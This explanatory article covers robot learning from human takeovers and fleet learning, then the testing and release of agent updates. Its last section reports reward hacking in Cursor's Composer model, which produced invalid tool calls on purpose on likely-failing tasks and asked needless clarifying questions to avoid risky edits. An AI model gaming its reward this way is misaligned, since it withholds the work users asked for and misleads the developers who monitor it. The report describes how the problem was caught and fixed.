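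The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Plain imitation didn't improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were nearly all the same and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario, the program trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

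### Letting the person choose the moment

DAgger's third step is awkward with a real robot, because the expert would have to say exactly how far the robot's arm should move in hundreds of recorded situations, without controlling the arm or seeing the result. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this unnatural for tasks such as driving, where timing matters.

A 2018 version of DAgger called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when to take over from the robot. The software saves the person's actions during each takeover as new training examples. These examples still come from situations the robot reached itself, but only from those in which the person chose to act. The person also has to watch the robot the whole time it works.

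### Sirius and the two seconds before a takeover

Liu and colleagues introduced a system called Sirius in their 2022 paper "Robot Learning on the Job." They presented the paper in 2023 at a robotics conference, which nominated it for best paper.

Sirius also learns from the robot's unaided work, using the timing of takeovers to separate good actions from bad ones. It assumes the robot was doing well enough while the person let it continue, and badly just before the person stepped in. The operator in Liu and colleagues' study took about two seconds to react, so Sirius treats the 15 robot actions before each takeover as bad examples.

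The system sorts all its data into four groups. Each example in group c gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the group's actual share of the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Takeovers always get half, and the moments before them get nothing. The original demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. Suppose that the data have the following shares:

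| Group | Actual share | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Takeovers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Robot actions just before takeovers | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Training is then behavioural cloning with these weights, so one takeover action counts as much as ten ordinary robot actions.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two real ones, fitting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of work and retraining, its success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods. Each real result came from 32 trials without human help. Success was highest when takeovers made up half of the training data.

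Takeovers also helped the researchers decide what data to delete. In one simulated task, the system had collected more than 3,000 attempts. The researchers discarded those with the fewest takeovers first until 500 remained. Training on these worked at least as well as training on everything and took half as long. Only one operator took part in each experiment, so the two-second rule may not suit a slower or more cautious person.

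### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

A robot that learns by imitation cannot outperform the person it copies. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, and it can use takeovers in three ways.

One way to use takeovers is to treat them as extra data. A system called HIL-SERL stores the person's actions along with the robot's and learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and takeovers, because the robot rarely succeeds alone at first. If another action earns more reward than the person's, the robot can learn to prefer it.

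Another approach is to treat a takeover as a preference for the person's actions over the robot's. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a method called HAPO that uses such preferences to steer a robot away from failed actions and towards corrective ones.

The third is to treat the takeover as a penalty. In Luo and colleagues' method, the robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid situations that make people step in. In their example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, while the penalty can teach it to avoid getting so close. Sirius would ignore the car's actions in the last two seconds before the takeover.

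This method needs no other reward, but it depends on people stepping in at the right moments. The researchers tested this in a simulation in which a robot hand had to rotate a pen. The simulated expert usually took over when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, or in another version at random. These are the scores, with 100 for an excellent policy:

| Expert's own score | Penalty, well-timed takeovers | Penalty, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
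|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| About 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

When takeovers were well timed, the robot became much better than a poor expert. The middle row is like having a supervisor who can tell that a gear is going on crooked but isn't very good at straightening it. With a real person stepping in, a robot arm learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation.

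### When the person's corrections are clumsy

Controlling a robot remotely is difficult, and people are better at some parts of a task than at others. Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied where the task needed precision.

Their system, SiLRI, therefore decides separately for each situation s how closely to follow the person. Training reduces the loss

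[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × ‖a − h‖²] / [1 + λ(s)]

Here Q is the estimated future reward for the robot's action a, and h is the average action a person would take. If λ is 3, staying close to the person gets three quarters of the weight and the reward gets one quarter. If λ is 0, only the reward counts. The software raises λ when the robot's actions differ from h by more than people's own actions vary.

In the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100% after 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger was better for the first ten minutes in most of the researchers' tests, but on this task its success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy takeovers entered its data. In a final test, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 trials, HG-DAgger in eight and HIL-SERL in none. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot reached for it, SiLRI succeeded in only eight.

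The operator's skill also mattered. In a task of pushing an object into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. After about an hour of training, SiLRI's success rate averaged around 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, and its results varied much more. Each method had only one training run per operator, so these figures are rough.

In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to each part of a movement. Most of them work for the robot maker AgiBot. When people corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in one joint of the arm as in another. BEE divides each squared deviation from the person's expected correction by the variance of people's corrections in that direction, so the same deviation counts a ninth as much where the spread is three times as large.

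BEE averaged 91.2% over three real tasks and one simulated one. RLT, an earlier method that also uses takeovers, averaged 57.5% with the same amount of data. On the charging task, RLT reached 96.7% with about three times as much data, so at least part of BEE's advantage is that it learns from less data.

Takeovers are even clumsier with humanoid robots, because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system from the robot maker XPENG in which the operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, waits for the operator to copy its posture, and then hands over control. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the robot's hand back. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the useful recovery that follows.

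The reward is −1 for every step, which favours quick work, and −500 for a failure. If a person takes over, the −500 comes at the end of the adaptation stage, so the hesitant movements don't count as part of a good recovery. In the whiteboard task described below, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%. The final system reached 80% with a more suitable planning length than either of these versions used. With 20 trials each, a 15-point difference is only three trials.

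ROVE also gives better outcomes more influence when it estimates how promising a situation is. Suppose half the recorded attempts from one position needed 100 more steps and half needed 300. With each step counted as −1, the average value is −200, but ROVE weights the better outcome at 0.7 and the worse one at 0.3, so its estimate is −160. It then labels as good examples the 30% of movements that most improve the situation, whether the person or the robot made them.

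The robot had to erase marks from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every takeover, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. These are the results for BEE's real tasks and for ROVE:

| System and task | Trials | Success at the start | Success at the end | Time under human control during collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEE, plugging in a charger | 60 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
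| BEE, hanging up a snack packet | 60 | 0.0% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| BEE, aligning a cloth | 60 | 36.7% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| ROVE, erasing a whiteboard | 20 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 25.5% |
| ROVE, putting bread in a toaster | 30 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 4.5% |

The two systems used different robots, and BEE's charger and cloth results cover only the final, precise part of the task. For each real task, BEE used about 20 recordings of corrections and 70 further attempts, while ROVE used at least 220 demonstrations and 230 attempts with the robot, along with 180 videos of people doing the task. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that this kind of training occupies both a physical robot and an operator, which makes it expensive to extend to many sites.

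### Learning within one working session

Sirius and ROVE collect a batch of experience and then retrain. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that instead trains while the robot works. It saves a new version of the model after every five successful attempts. The robot switches to the new version only between attempts, so its behaviour doesn't change halfway through a movement.

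TIDE divides each attempt into overlapping blocks of 50 actions. It labels a block "human" if all its actions came from the person and "policy" if they all came from the robot, and it leaves out mixed blocks. The model receives the label as an input during training, and the software always sets it to "human" when the robot is working. The robot can therefore learn about the task from its own actions while still trying to act like the person. Unlike Sirius, TIDE keeps the robot's actions from just before a takeover, but it discards every attempt that ends in failure.

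Gu and colleagues tested TIDE with a two-armed robot on four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging up a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each policy had 20 trials per task, with no takeovers allowed. TIDE did better on every task than the starting policy, and better than a policy given the same amount of new data in the form of ordinary demonstrations.

The closest comparison was a policy that stayed fixed while the researchers collected takeovers and then received the same amount of training. TIDE completed the same number of trials with the screwdriver bit, one more in each towel task and two more with the chain. These differences are too small to show that learning during the session gives a better final robot, and Gu and colleagues call the results comparable. TIDE's advantage is that the robot improves sooner. Each session took less than an hour, including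 training, which needed eight high-end processors.

Collecting the screwdriver data took 41 successful attempts and 21.6 minutes of robot movement. The person was in control for 3.7% of that time, or about 48 seconds, but had to supervise throughout. The robot completed 80% of the intermediate goals on average, compared with 65% when training left out the source labels and 67.5% when it used only the person's actions from the session. The robot's own successful work therefore helped, as long as labels distinguished it from the person's. The researchers ran each session only once and didn't test whether the robot kept its older skills.

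### What a takeover does not reveal

A recording of a takeover doesn't show why the person stepped in. Suppose an operator lifts a mug that a robot is moving towards a coffee machine. The mug may have been about to hit the machine, or the operator may have wanted it to approach the tray from above. The recorded movement would be the same in both cases, but what the robot should learn for the next coffee machine depends on the operator's reason.

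Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, ask the operator to describe the problem in words. A model that understands images and text combines the description with the recording and writes a short program. The program calculates a cost:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term might measure how close the mug is to the machine, while the task term keeps the robot moving towards its goal, and λ sets the balance between them. The software checks that the gated correction score was higher before the takeover than during it, and has the model revise the program if it wasn't. While the robot works, its main model proposes several movements, and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The main model's weights stay frozen, so the lesson is kept in the written program and the main model isn't retrained.

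In a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, the robot succeeded in 84% of 25 new scenes after eight explained corrections. HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many corrections. In another test, a program based on a single correction prevented the robot from hitting the machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that a program can fit the recorded takeovers and still capture the wrong reason for them. Their programs also can't directly describe forces, so "don't grip the cup so hard" would be difficult to teach.

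The recording doesn't show whether the takeover was necessary either. If a nervous operator steps in when the gear was going on correctly, Sirius throws away 15 good actions and Luo and colleagues' method penalizes one. OopsieRecover sets its trigger threshold to the lowest gated correction score recorded just before any takeover of the same type, so one needless takeover could lower the threshold and make it interfere too often. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning and made the robot dependent on help, so they gave SiLRI's operators written rules about when to step in. In ROVE's toaster task, the operators usually waited until the robot had failed to insert the bread three to five times. Waiting gave better evidence that the robot needed help, but it would be a bad policy if a failed attempt could break something.

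Once a person takes over, there is also no way to see what the robot would have done next. Tan and colleagues' software agent could retry a task in a copy of the files, but nobody can return a real gear, arm and shaft to exactly the same position and let the robot continue. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the expert could compare the estimated value of its own action with that of the robot's before taking over, but a human supervisor has to guess how the two compare.

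This also makes it hard to judge a robot's progress from the number of takeovers. In TIDE's screwdriver task, the person's share of control fell during the session, but Gu and colleagues caution that this doesn't by itself show that the robot learned. The supervisor might have become more patient, for example. With Sirius, the person and robot together completed every task, even in the early rounds when the robot still needed a lot of help.

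## Learning on production lines and across robot fleets

In most of the takeover experiments, one person watched one robot in a laboratory. In a factory, a robot also has to keep pace with the line, pass quality checks and work safely near people who are busy with something else. A company with many robots may want all of them to learn from a correction given to one.

### An electric-motor line in Pohang

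Kim, Nguyen and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on a live production line in Pohang, South Korea (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026). They all work for Neuromeka, the robot maker that owns the factory.

One robot arm picks up a motor core lying at a random angle on a table, sets it in a holder and pushes three cables into holes in its circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance. The other arm solders each cable in place. Machines already did the rest of the work on the line, but people had done this step by hand because the cables bend and the holes vary slightly in position.

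Most of the robot's program is fixed. Engineers set the order of the steps and taught the robot the movements that never vary. They used learning only where the parts differ from one motor to the next, and for a safety monitor. These are the amounts of real-world data for the work itself:

| Learned part | Initial data | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping the motor | 8 min 11 s | none | 8 min 11 s |
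| Inserting a cable | 19 min 18 s | 16 s | 19 min 34 s |
| Positioning the soldering iron | 3 min 19 s | 38 s | 3 min 57 s |
| Finding the holes in camera images | 9 min 7 s | none | 9 min 7 s |

Corrections made up 1.4% of the data for insertion and 16% of the data for soldering, or 54 seconds in all. The engineers collected them with DAgger, recording demonstrations from the points where the first version of the policy failed. That version sometimes failed to recognise a finished insertion, so some of the recordings were extra examples of a cable sitting fully in its hole, which taught the robot when to stop.

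The robot needed so little data partly because the engineers simplified what it had to learn. For grasping, an operator put the gripper in the right position and then moved it around at random. Each camera image could then be labeled with the movement that would return the gripper to that position, so eight recordings were enough. For insertion and soldering, the policy receives small images cropped around the target hole, so it can learn one skill for all three holes.

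Kim and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the real robot, but gave it up because the robot's experiments kept damaging the soldering iron and the cables, and people had to step in so often. Recording the data took minutes, but developing and installing the system took more than a year.

### Five hours of production

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. A jam in the solder feeder caused one, and the other two happened because the operator forgot to load cables.

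The robot's average cycle time was 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 seconds for three experienced workers, whom the researchers timed 37 times in all. The robot's average excludes the time it lost when people came near. Over the whole run, the robot averaged about 172 seconds per motor, or 21 motors an hour. A worker who averages 141 seconds and takes a ten-minute break every hour also makes about 21.

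The main benefit is that the operator can do other work. The operator had to load and unload the robot only every 12 to 15 minutes and could test finished motors in between. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the factory's overall output by about 5%.

The reported quality-control pass rate of 99.4% is per cable. The robot inserted and soldered 324 cables, and 322 passed. The tests included hanging a 2.5 kg weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measuring the electrical resistance between them. Both failures involved the black cable. Each motor has only one, so the failures were in different motors, and 106 of the 108 motors (98%) were right the first time. In both cases, the cable vibrated as it snapped into the hole. The software ended the insertion when the cable was momentarily all the way in, but the cable then settled partway out. An operator found both faults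 during routine checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

The robot worked without a fence. A laser scanner monitored the area around it, and a neural network estimated where people or objects were. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something came within a zone reaching 30 to 60 cm beyond the table, and stopped if something entered the space where it was working. At the reduced speed, one arm could hit a person with up to 0.295 joules of energy, which is below the limit the researchers used for a hand (0.49 joules) but well above the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They relied on the robot's working height, below 1.2 metres, to make contact with a face unlikely, and calculated that slowing to 43% of normal speed would also meet the limit for a face. The monitoring system is a research prototype without safety certification, so this test alone wouldn't justify removing the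 fences in another factory.

The robot does not appear to have learned anything during the run. People's corrections went into its training data beforehand, and Kim and colleagues describe no training while it was making motors, although they do not say explicitly that the weights were fixed. When a force sensor detected a stuck cable, the robot followed a fixed rule to pull back a few millimetres and try again. The team later addressed the two failures with another rule, which checks for half a second that a cable stays in place and required no retraining. The run was therefore a short production trial of a robot that people had corrected during development, and it gives no evidence about learning on the job.

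### How a fleet learns

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, describe a system that did learn while its robots worked. It connects 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, the company that employs most of the researchers. The loop has five steps:

1. Developers train a starting policy. In this case they used 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, about a third of which showed failures. Some came from people deliberately exploring what could go wrong.
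2. Each robot receives a copy of the policy and starts work. A person can take over when a robot needs correcting.
3. At the end of each attempt, the robot uploads the recording, including any takeover. The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it didn't.
4. The recordings from all the robots go into a shared buffer, which is a pool of training data. A central system trains a single policy on roughly equal amounts of old and new data.
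5. After every 50 training steps, the system sends the new version to all the robots. Each robot loads it between attempts.

In an eight-hour test, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new version typically reached a robot 38 seconds after its release. A correction could therefore start to affect other robots within minutes.

Sirius gave takeovers extra weight, but this system treats a person's actions like the robot's own. Like HIL-SERL, it estimates the value of each action, in this case how likely the action is to lead to success. Making tea takes the robot several minutes, and the reward comes only at the end, so the system has to work backwards from later situations to earlier ones. The target value for a one-second block of actions is

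y = r + γᴴ × q(s′)

Here r is any reward received during the block, H is the number of actions in the block (30), s′ is the situation after it, and γ is 0.9999, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The system estimates the distribution of values for the recorded actions in s′, and q is a high percentile of that distribution.

Suppose ten recorded actions fit the moment after the tea leaves go into the pot. Seven have a value of 0.2 and three have a value of 0.8. With the settings used during fleet learning, the system would take roughly the 87th percentile, which is 0.8, rather than the average, which is 0.38. The target is then 0.997 × 0.8, or about 0.80. A good technique that only a few robots have found can therefore influence the shared policy before it becomes common. When the estimated values are widely spread, the system uses a lower percentile, which makes it more cautious.

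This choice mattered most on long tasks. When the researchers replaced it with a standard method that estimates a single value for each situation, the average score on those tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

### What four hours of fleet learning added

Wang and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks. Four were shop jobs, such as restocking a freezer and putting misplaced items back. The other four were making tea, fruit juice and cocktails, and packing shoes into a box, which usually took three to five minutes each. Each fleet-learning experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot data. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

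| Policy | Shop tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained on demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, trained on all the earlier data | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| HG-DAgger with fleet data | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The second row is the best baseline for judging fleet learning, because the fleet started from that policy. Against it, the four hours added 0.07 overall and 0.12 on the long tasks. The larger gain over the first row, 0.19, also reflects training on earlier failures and a different training method.

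Human judges scored every step of the long tasks, giving half a point for a small flaw or a success on the second try. A robot could therefore get a high score without ever serving the tea, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robot finished 91% of its attempts.

Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the time people were in control, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from corrections and how much from the robots' own attempts. They acknowledge that the learning method doesn't explicitly account for safety. The robots performed set tasks for an experiment, so the results don't show how the system would do in a working shop, where a spilled drink or a broken jar has consequences.

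### Ninety-six robots at one site

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues reported a much larger experiment by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI. It also took place at a dedicated site rather than in a working factory. The robots learned five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, connecting and placing a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories.

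People corrected the robots only in the first stage, which used fleets of up to 16. The researchers started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with HG-DAgger. They then tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data:

| Task | Before corrections | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 98.3% | – |
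| T-shirt | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% | – |
| Phone charger | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | – |
| Stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Phone packing | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

After learning from corrections on a single robot, the policy lost almost all of its ability to assemble a stool. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which didn't suit the robots in the test. Learning from corrections on four robots avoided this problem.

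However, each robot collected data for the same length of time, so four robots also produced four times as much data as one. The experiment can't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. That would require a comparison with one robot that had worked four times as long.

Adding robots helped only up to a point. The stool policy got worse when the fleet grew from eight to 16 robots, possibly because there were too few people to watch and correct them all.

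In the second stage, people gave no more corrections. They reset the objects and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy learned by imitating the fleet's own successes. When an attempt failed, the software took about three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It kept the ten closest matches, extended each by a second on either side and raised the priority of the actions in them:

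new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

The overlap is the share of a one-second block of actions that falls within a match. A block starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely within one match, its priority becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. A block outside every match drops to 0.44, so the model trains on the matching block more than three times as often. If one robot keeps dropping the lid of the phone box, the shared policy trains more on the actions of robots that closed it properly. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, this search raised the success rate from 64.2% to 86.7%.

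For phone packing, the second stage began with a policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time, trained on corrections from fleets of several sizes. Learning with only four or eight robots made it worse, while larger fleets improved it:

| Robots in the second stage | Success at phone packing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

RLT, a different method, started from the same policy and reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts on a single robot, nearly as good as the 16-robot result in the table. But a person controlled the robot for about 40% of that training. In the 96-robot run, people didn't have to correct the robots, but they still had to judge and reset 9,834 attempts.

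That run lasted a working day with an hour's break for lunch. Some part of the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have completed just a third as many attempts if every update had waited for all 96 robots to finish.

### AgiBot's pilot with Longcheer

AgiBot had already announced a factory pilot with the Chinese electronics manufacturer Longcheer Technology in November 2025. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the company said its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes instead of weeks, coped with differences in the position and size of parts, and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation.

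The report doesn't give the number of attempts, hours or products behind the 100% figure, so a perfect record could mean 20 completed tasks or 20,000. It also doesn't compare the result with the line's earlier performance or mention whether people corrected the robots. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, had helped develop HIL-SERL, which uses takeovers, but the robots at Longcheer may not have learned that way.

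The setting is unclear as well. The Robot Report calls it an active line and a pilot production line, while AgiBot referred to "near-production conditions". The two companies planned to extend the system to more consumer electronics and to car parts. AgiBot's researchers have since taken part in both fleet studies above, but neither study includes results from Longcheer, so the studies can't confirm what AgiBot said about the pilot.

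### When one correction changes every robot

A fleet encounters rare problems much sooner than a single robot. In the 96-robot run, each robot made about 100 attempts in a day. A problem that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would turn up about every ten days on any one robot, but almost ten times a day across the fleet. If an operator shows one robot how to deal with it, the others can benefit before they have the same problem.

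One correction usually has a small effect, though. A ten-second takeover makes up less than 1/20,000 of the 60 hours of data that Wang and colleagues' fleet collected. Developers can give takeovers more weight, as Sirius does, but this also gives mistaken takeovers more influence.

An operator's habits are a greater risk than a single mistake, because they can appear in hundreds of corrections. Yu and colleagues asked six people to pack the phone by controlling a robot remotely. Two succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, while another succeeded in only five. If the least successful operator supervised a large share of the fleet, the shared policy could learn that person's clumsy movements and repeat them on every robot.

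Mistakes can also do more damage before anyone notices them. The 96 robots together completed 24 attempts a minute, so a bad update that went unnoticed for ten minutes could affect about 240 attempts, compared with two or three on a single robot.

Companies may want one person to supervise many robots, which leaves less time to watch each one. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists Fleet-DAgger, SiriusFleet and ARMADA as systems that assign operators to robots or ask for help only when necessary. But a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing may not ask for help, so its mistake could enter the shared data uncorrected.

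A correction that helps in one factory can also cause problems in another. Suppose an operator teaches a robot to push cables in harder because the holes are tight. In a second factory with looser holes, the same force might bend the cables. A shared policy can learn both behaviors only if its camera images, other sensors or instructions indicate which kind of hole it is dealing with. Otherwise, each factory's corrections may undo the other's. Results can vary even among robots of the same model at the same site. In the 96-robot run, some succeeded in most of their attempts, while others failed in most of theirs. Yu and colleagues tested their final policies on unfamiliar robots, but only of that same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections would carry over to other models.

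## How updates are tested, released and traced

When many robots or office workers share one agent, a bad update can affect all of them within minutes. Companies therefore test updates before release and keep records so they can look for the cause if something goes wrong.

### From a correction to a new version

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. A guide that the company published in November 2026 describes a release process for it. The process can change an agent's instructions, its skill files, the descriptions of its tools or the choice of model, but it leaves the weights alone. If the accounts department used it, the clerk's correction about delivery charges would go through roughly these stages:

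| Stage | Who decides | What can get through unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: software records the agent's work and scores it | Software | Mistakes that nobody reports and the scores don't reflect |
| Diagnosis: the team rules out other causes, such as a broken tool or a new kind of request | The team running the agent | A wrong diagnosis |
| Filtering: software picks varied conversations and removes private content, then people check the labels | Software, then reviewers | Rare mistakes outside the sample |
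| Candidate change: an optimizer proposes new versions and ranks them | Software | Changes that help only with the chosen examples |
| Review: an engineer reads the proposed change | The engineer | Side effects that are hard to foresee from the wording |
| Regression test: the candidate repeats work on cases the optimizer hasn't seen | A rule the team wrote beforehand | Any kind of case missing from the test |
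| Limited release: a few users get the new version first | The team | Mistakes too rare to occur in a small trial |
| Monitoring and rollback: the team restores the old version if results get worse | The team, after an alert | Harm done before the alert |

The clerk takes part only at the beginning and doesn't see the final wording, though they would notice at once if the $50 limit had become $500. The engineer who approves the change may never have heard of the packaging supplier. The department could send the finished rule back to the clerk, but this would add another delay.

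Some mistakes never enter the update process because nothing flags them. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, describes a shop's support agent that promised a customer a full $33 refund for an order cancelled after four hours. The shop charges a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The software logged no error and the response time was normal. The only evidence of the mistake was the trace, the saved record of the request, the agent's steps and its answer.

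Other products leave out most of these stages. *Microsoft Power Apps MCP Server Now Teaches Itself From User Corrections* describes a feature for agents that enter data in Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building business software. When a user corrects the agent, the software stores the correction and the agent applies it to the next similar task. Individual corrections then combine into patterns for the whole organisation, and one example is an agent that processes invoices. The loop runs automatically, so unless the company adds its own review, a clerk's correction changes how the agent works without anyone else approving it.

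### What a regression test can miss

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* (June 2026) uses an invented example to explain why a fix needs testing against old cases. An agent that approves business trips lets a $4,800 trip through without a vice-president's approval, because it never called the tool that checks the budget. The developers add a rule about costs, and the agent now handles that trip correctly. But it also starts sending every emergency trip to a manager, although it handled those trips well before. Rewording the rule fixes the emergency trips but breaks two other cases.

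Running every candidate on every old case catches such problems only if the test includes cases that reveal them. Microsoft says it requires a developer's approval because it has seen fixes pass the whole test and then fail on other requests. A developer may spot a rule that is too broad, but can't predict its effect on thousands of future requests. At that time, an approved version replaced the old one for everybody at once. The November guide includes a limited release, but the customer's team has to build the part that decides which users get the new version.

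The size of the test also matters. Suppose that the invoice agent gets 90% of 400 test invoices right. If these are a random sample of its work, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. A new version that is really two points worse could easily get the same score. Small losses can also add up. If the rule allows a drop of one point and compares each candidate only with the version before it, ten releases could cost ten points without any of them failing. Comparing candidates with a fixed older version as well would prevent this.

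A limited release has a similar weakness. If a new version makes a certain mistake on a share p of invoices, the chance of seeing it at least once in n invoices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a mistake affects one invoice in 200, a trial of 100 invoices has only a 39% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 invoices, and somebody still has to recognise the mistake.

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* warns that a test in Foundry runs the agent's real tools, so it can change live systems even if nobody releases the candidate. An invoice agent with bank access, tested on last month's work, could pay those invoices again, so the department would need a separate test account and a copy of the ledger.

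Repeating old work is also an imperfect test of a fix, because a past mistake may not recur even without the fix if the model's output varies or the data have changed. Foundry therefore tests the unchanged agent first and judges a fix only on mistakes that this agent repeats. When there are too few conversations, Foundry may use the same ones to propose a change and to test it. It reports this to the developer, who should not assume that the fix will work on new conversations.

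### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor updates the weights of a coding model much faster than this. Composer is a model that edits code and runs commands for programmers, and in March 2026 the company explained how it trains the model on their reactions. Each cycle, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe, takes about five hours:

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
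2. Software collects billions of tokens from this work and turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company releases it and the next cycle begins.

Jackson and colleagues don't mention a person who approves each release. A reviewer would have to judge almost five checkpoints a day, each with weight changes that nobody can read. Releases are this frequent to keep the training data on-policy or nearly so. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

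Cursor compared two versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. It reported that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%, but it gave no starting values or margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. Both versions were in use over the same period, so programmers' growing experience should not explain the differences.

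### How training exploited Composer's reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward by a route that doesn't serve its purpose. It happened to Composer at least twice.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's software discarded every example with an invalid call. Training then made Composer more likely to produce an invalid call on purpose when it would probably fail at a task, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

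Invented numbers show why this paid off only on hard tasks. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1:

| Task | Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Discarding examples with broken calls can indirectly make those calls more common. Training on the remaining examples of hard tasks makes ordinary attempts less likely, and since the probabilities have to add up to 1, broken calls can gain some of the lost probability. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

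The second case was harder to recognise, since asking a question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward set c, the cost of an interruption in the earlier rule for when an agent should ask, close to zero, although it was not zero for the programmer. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive never reversed, so without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the decline in monitoring and changed the reward function until the share was stable, but they don't describe the new formula.

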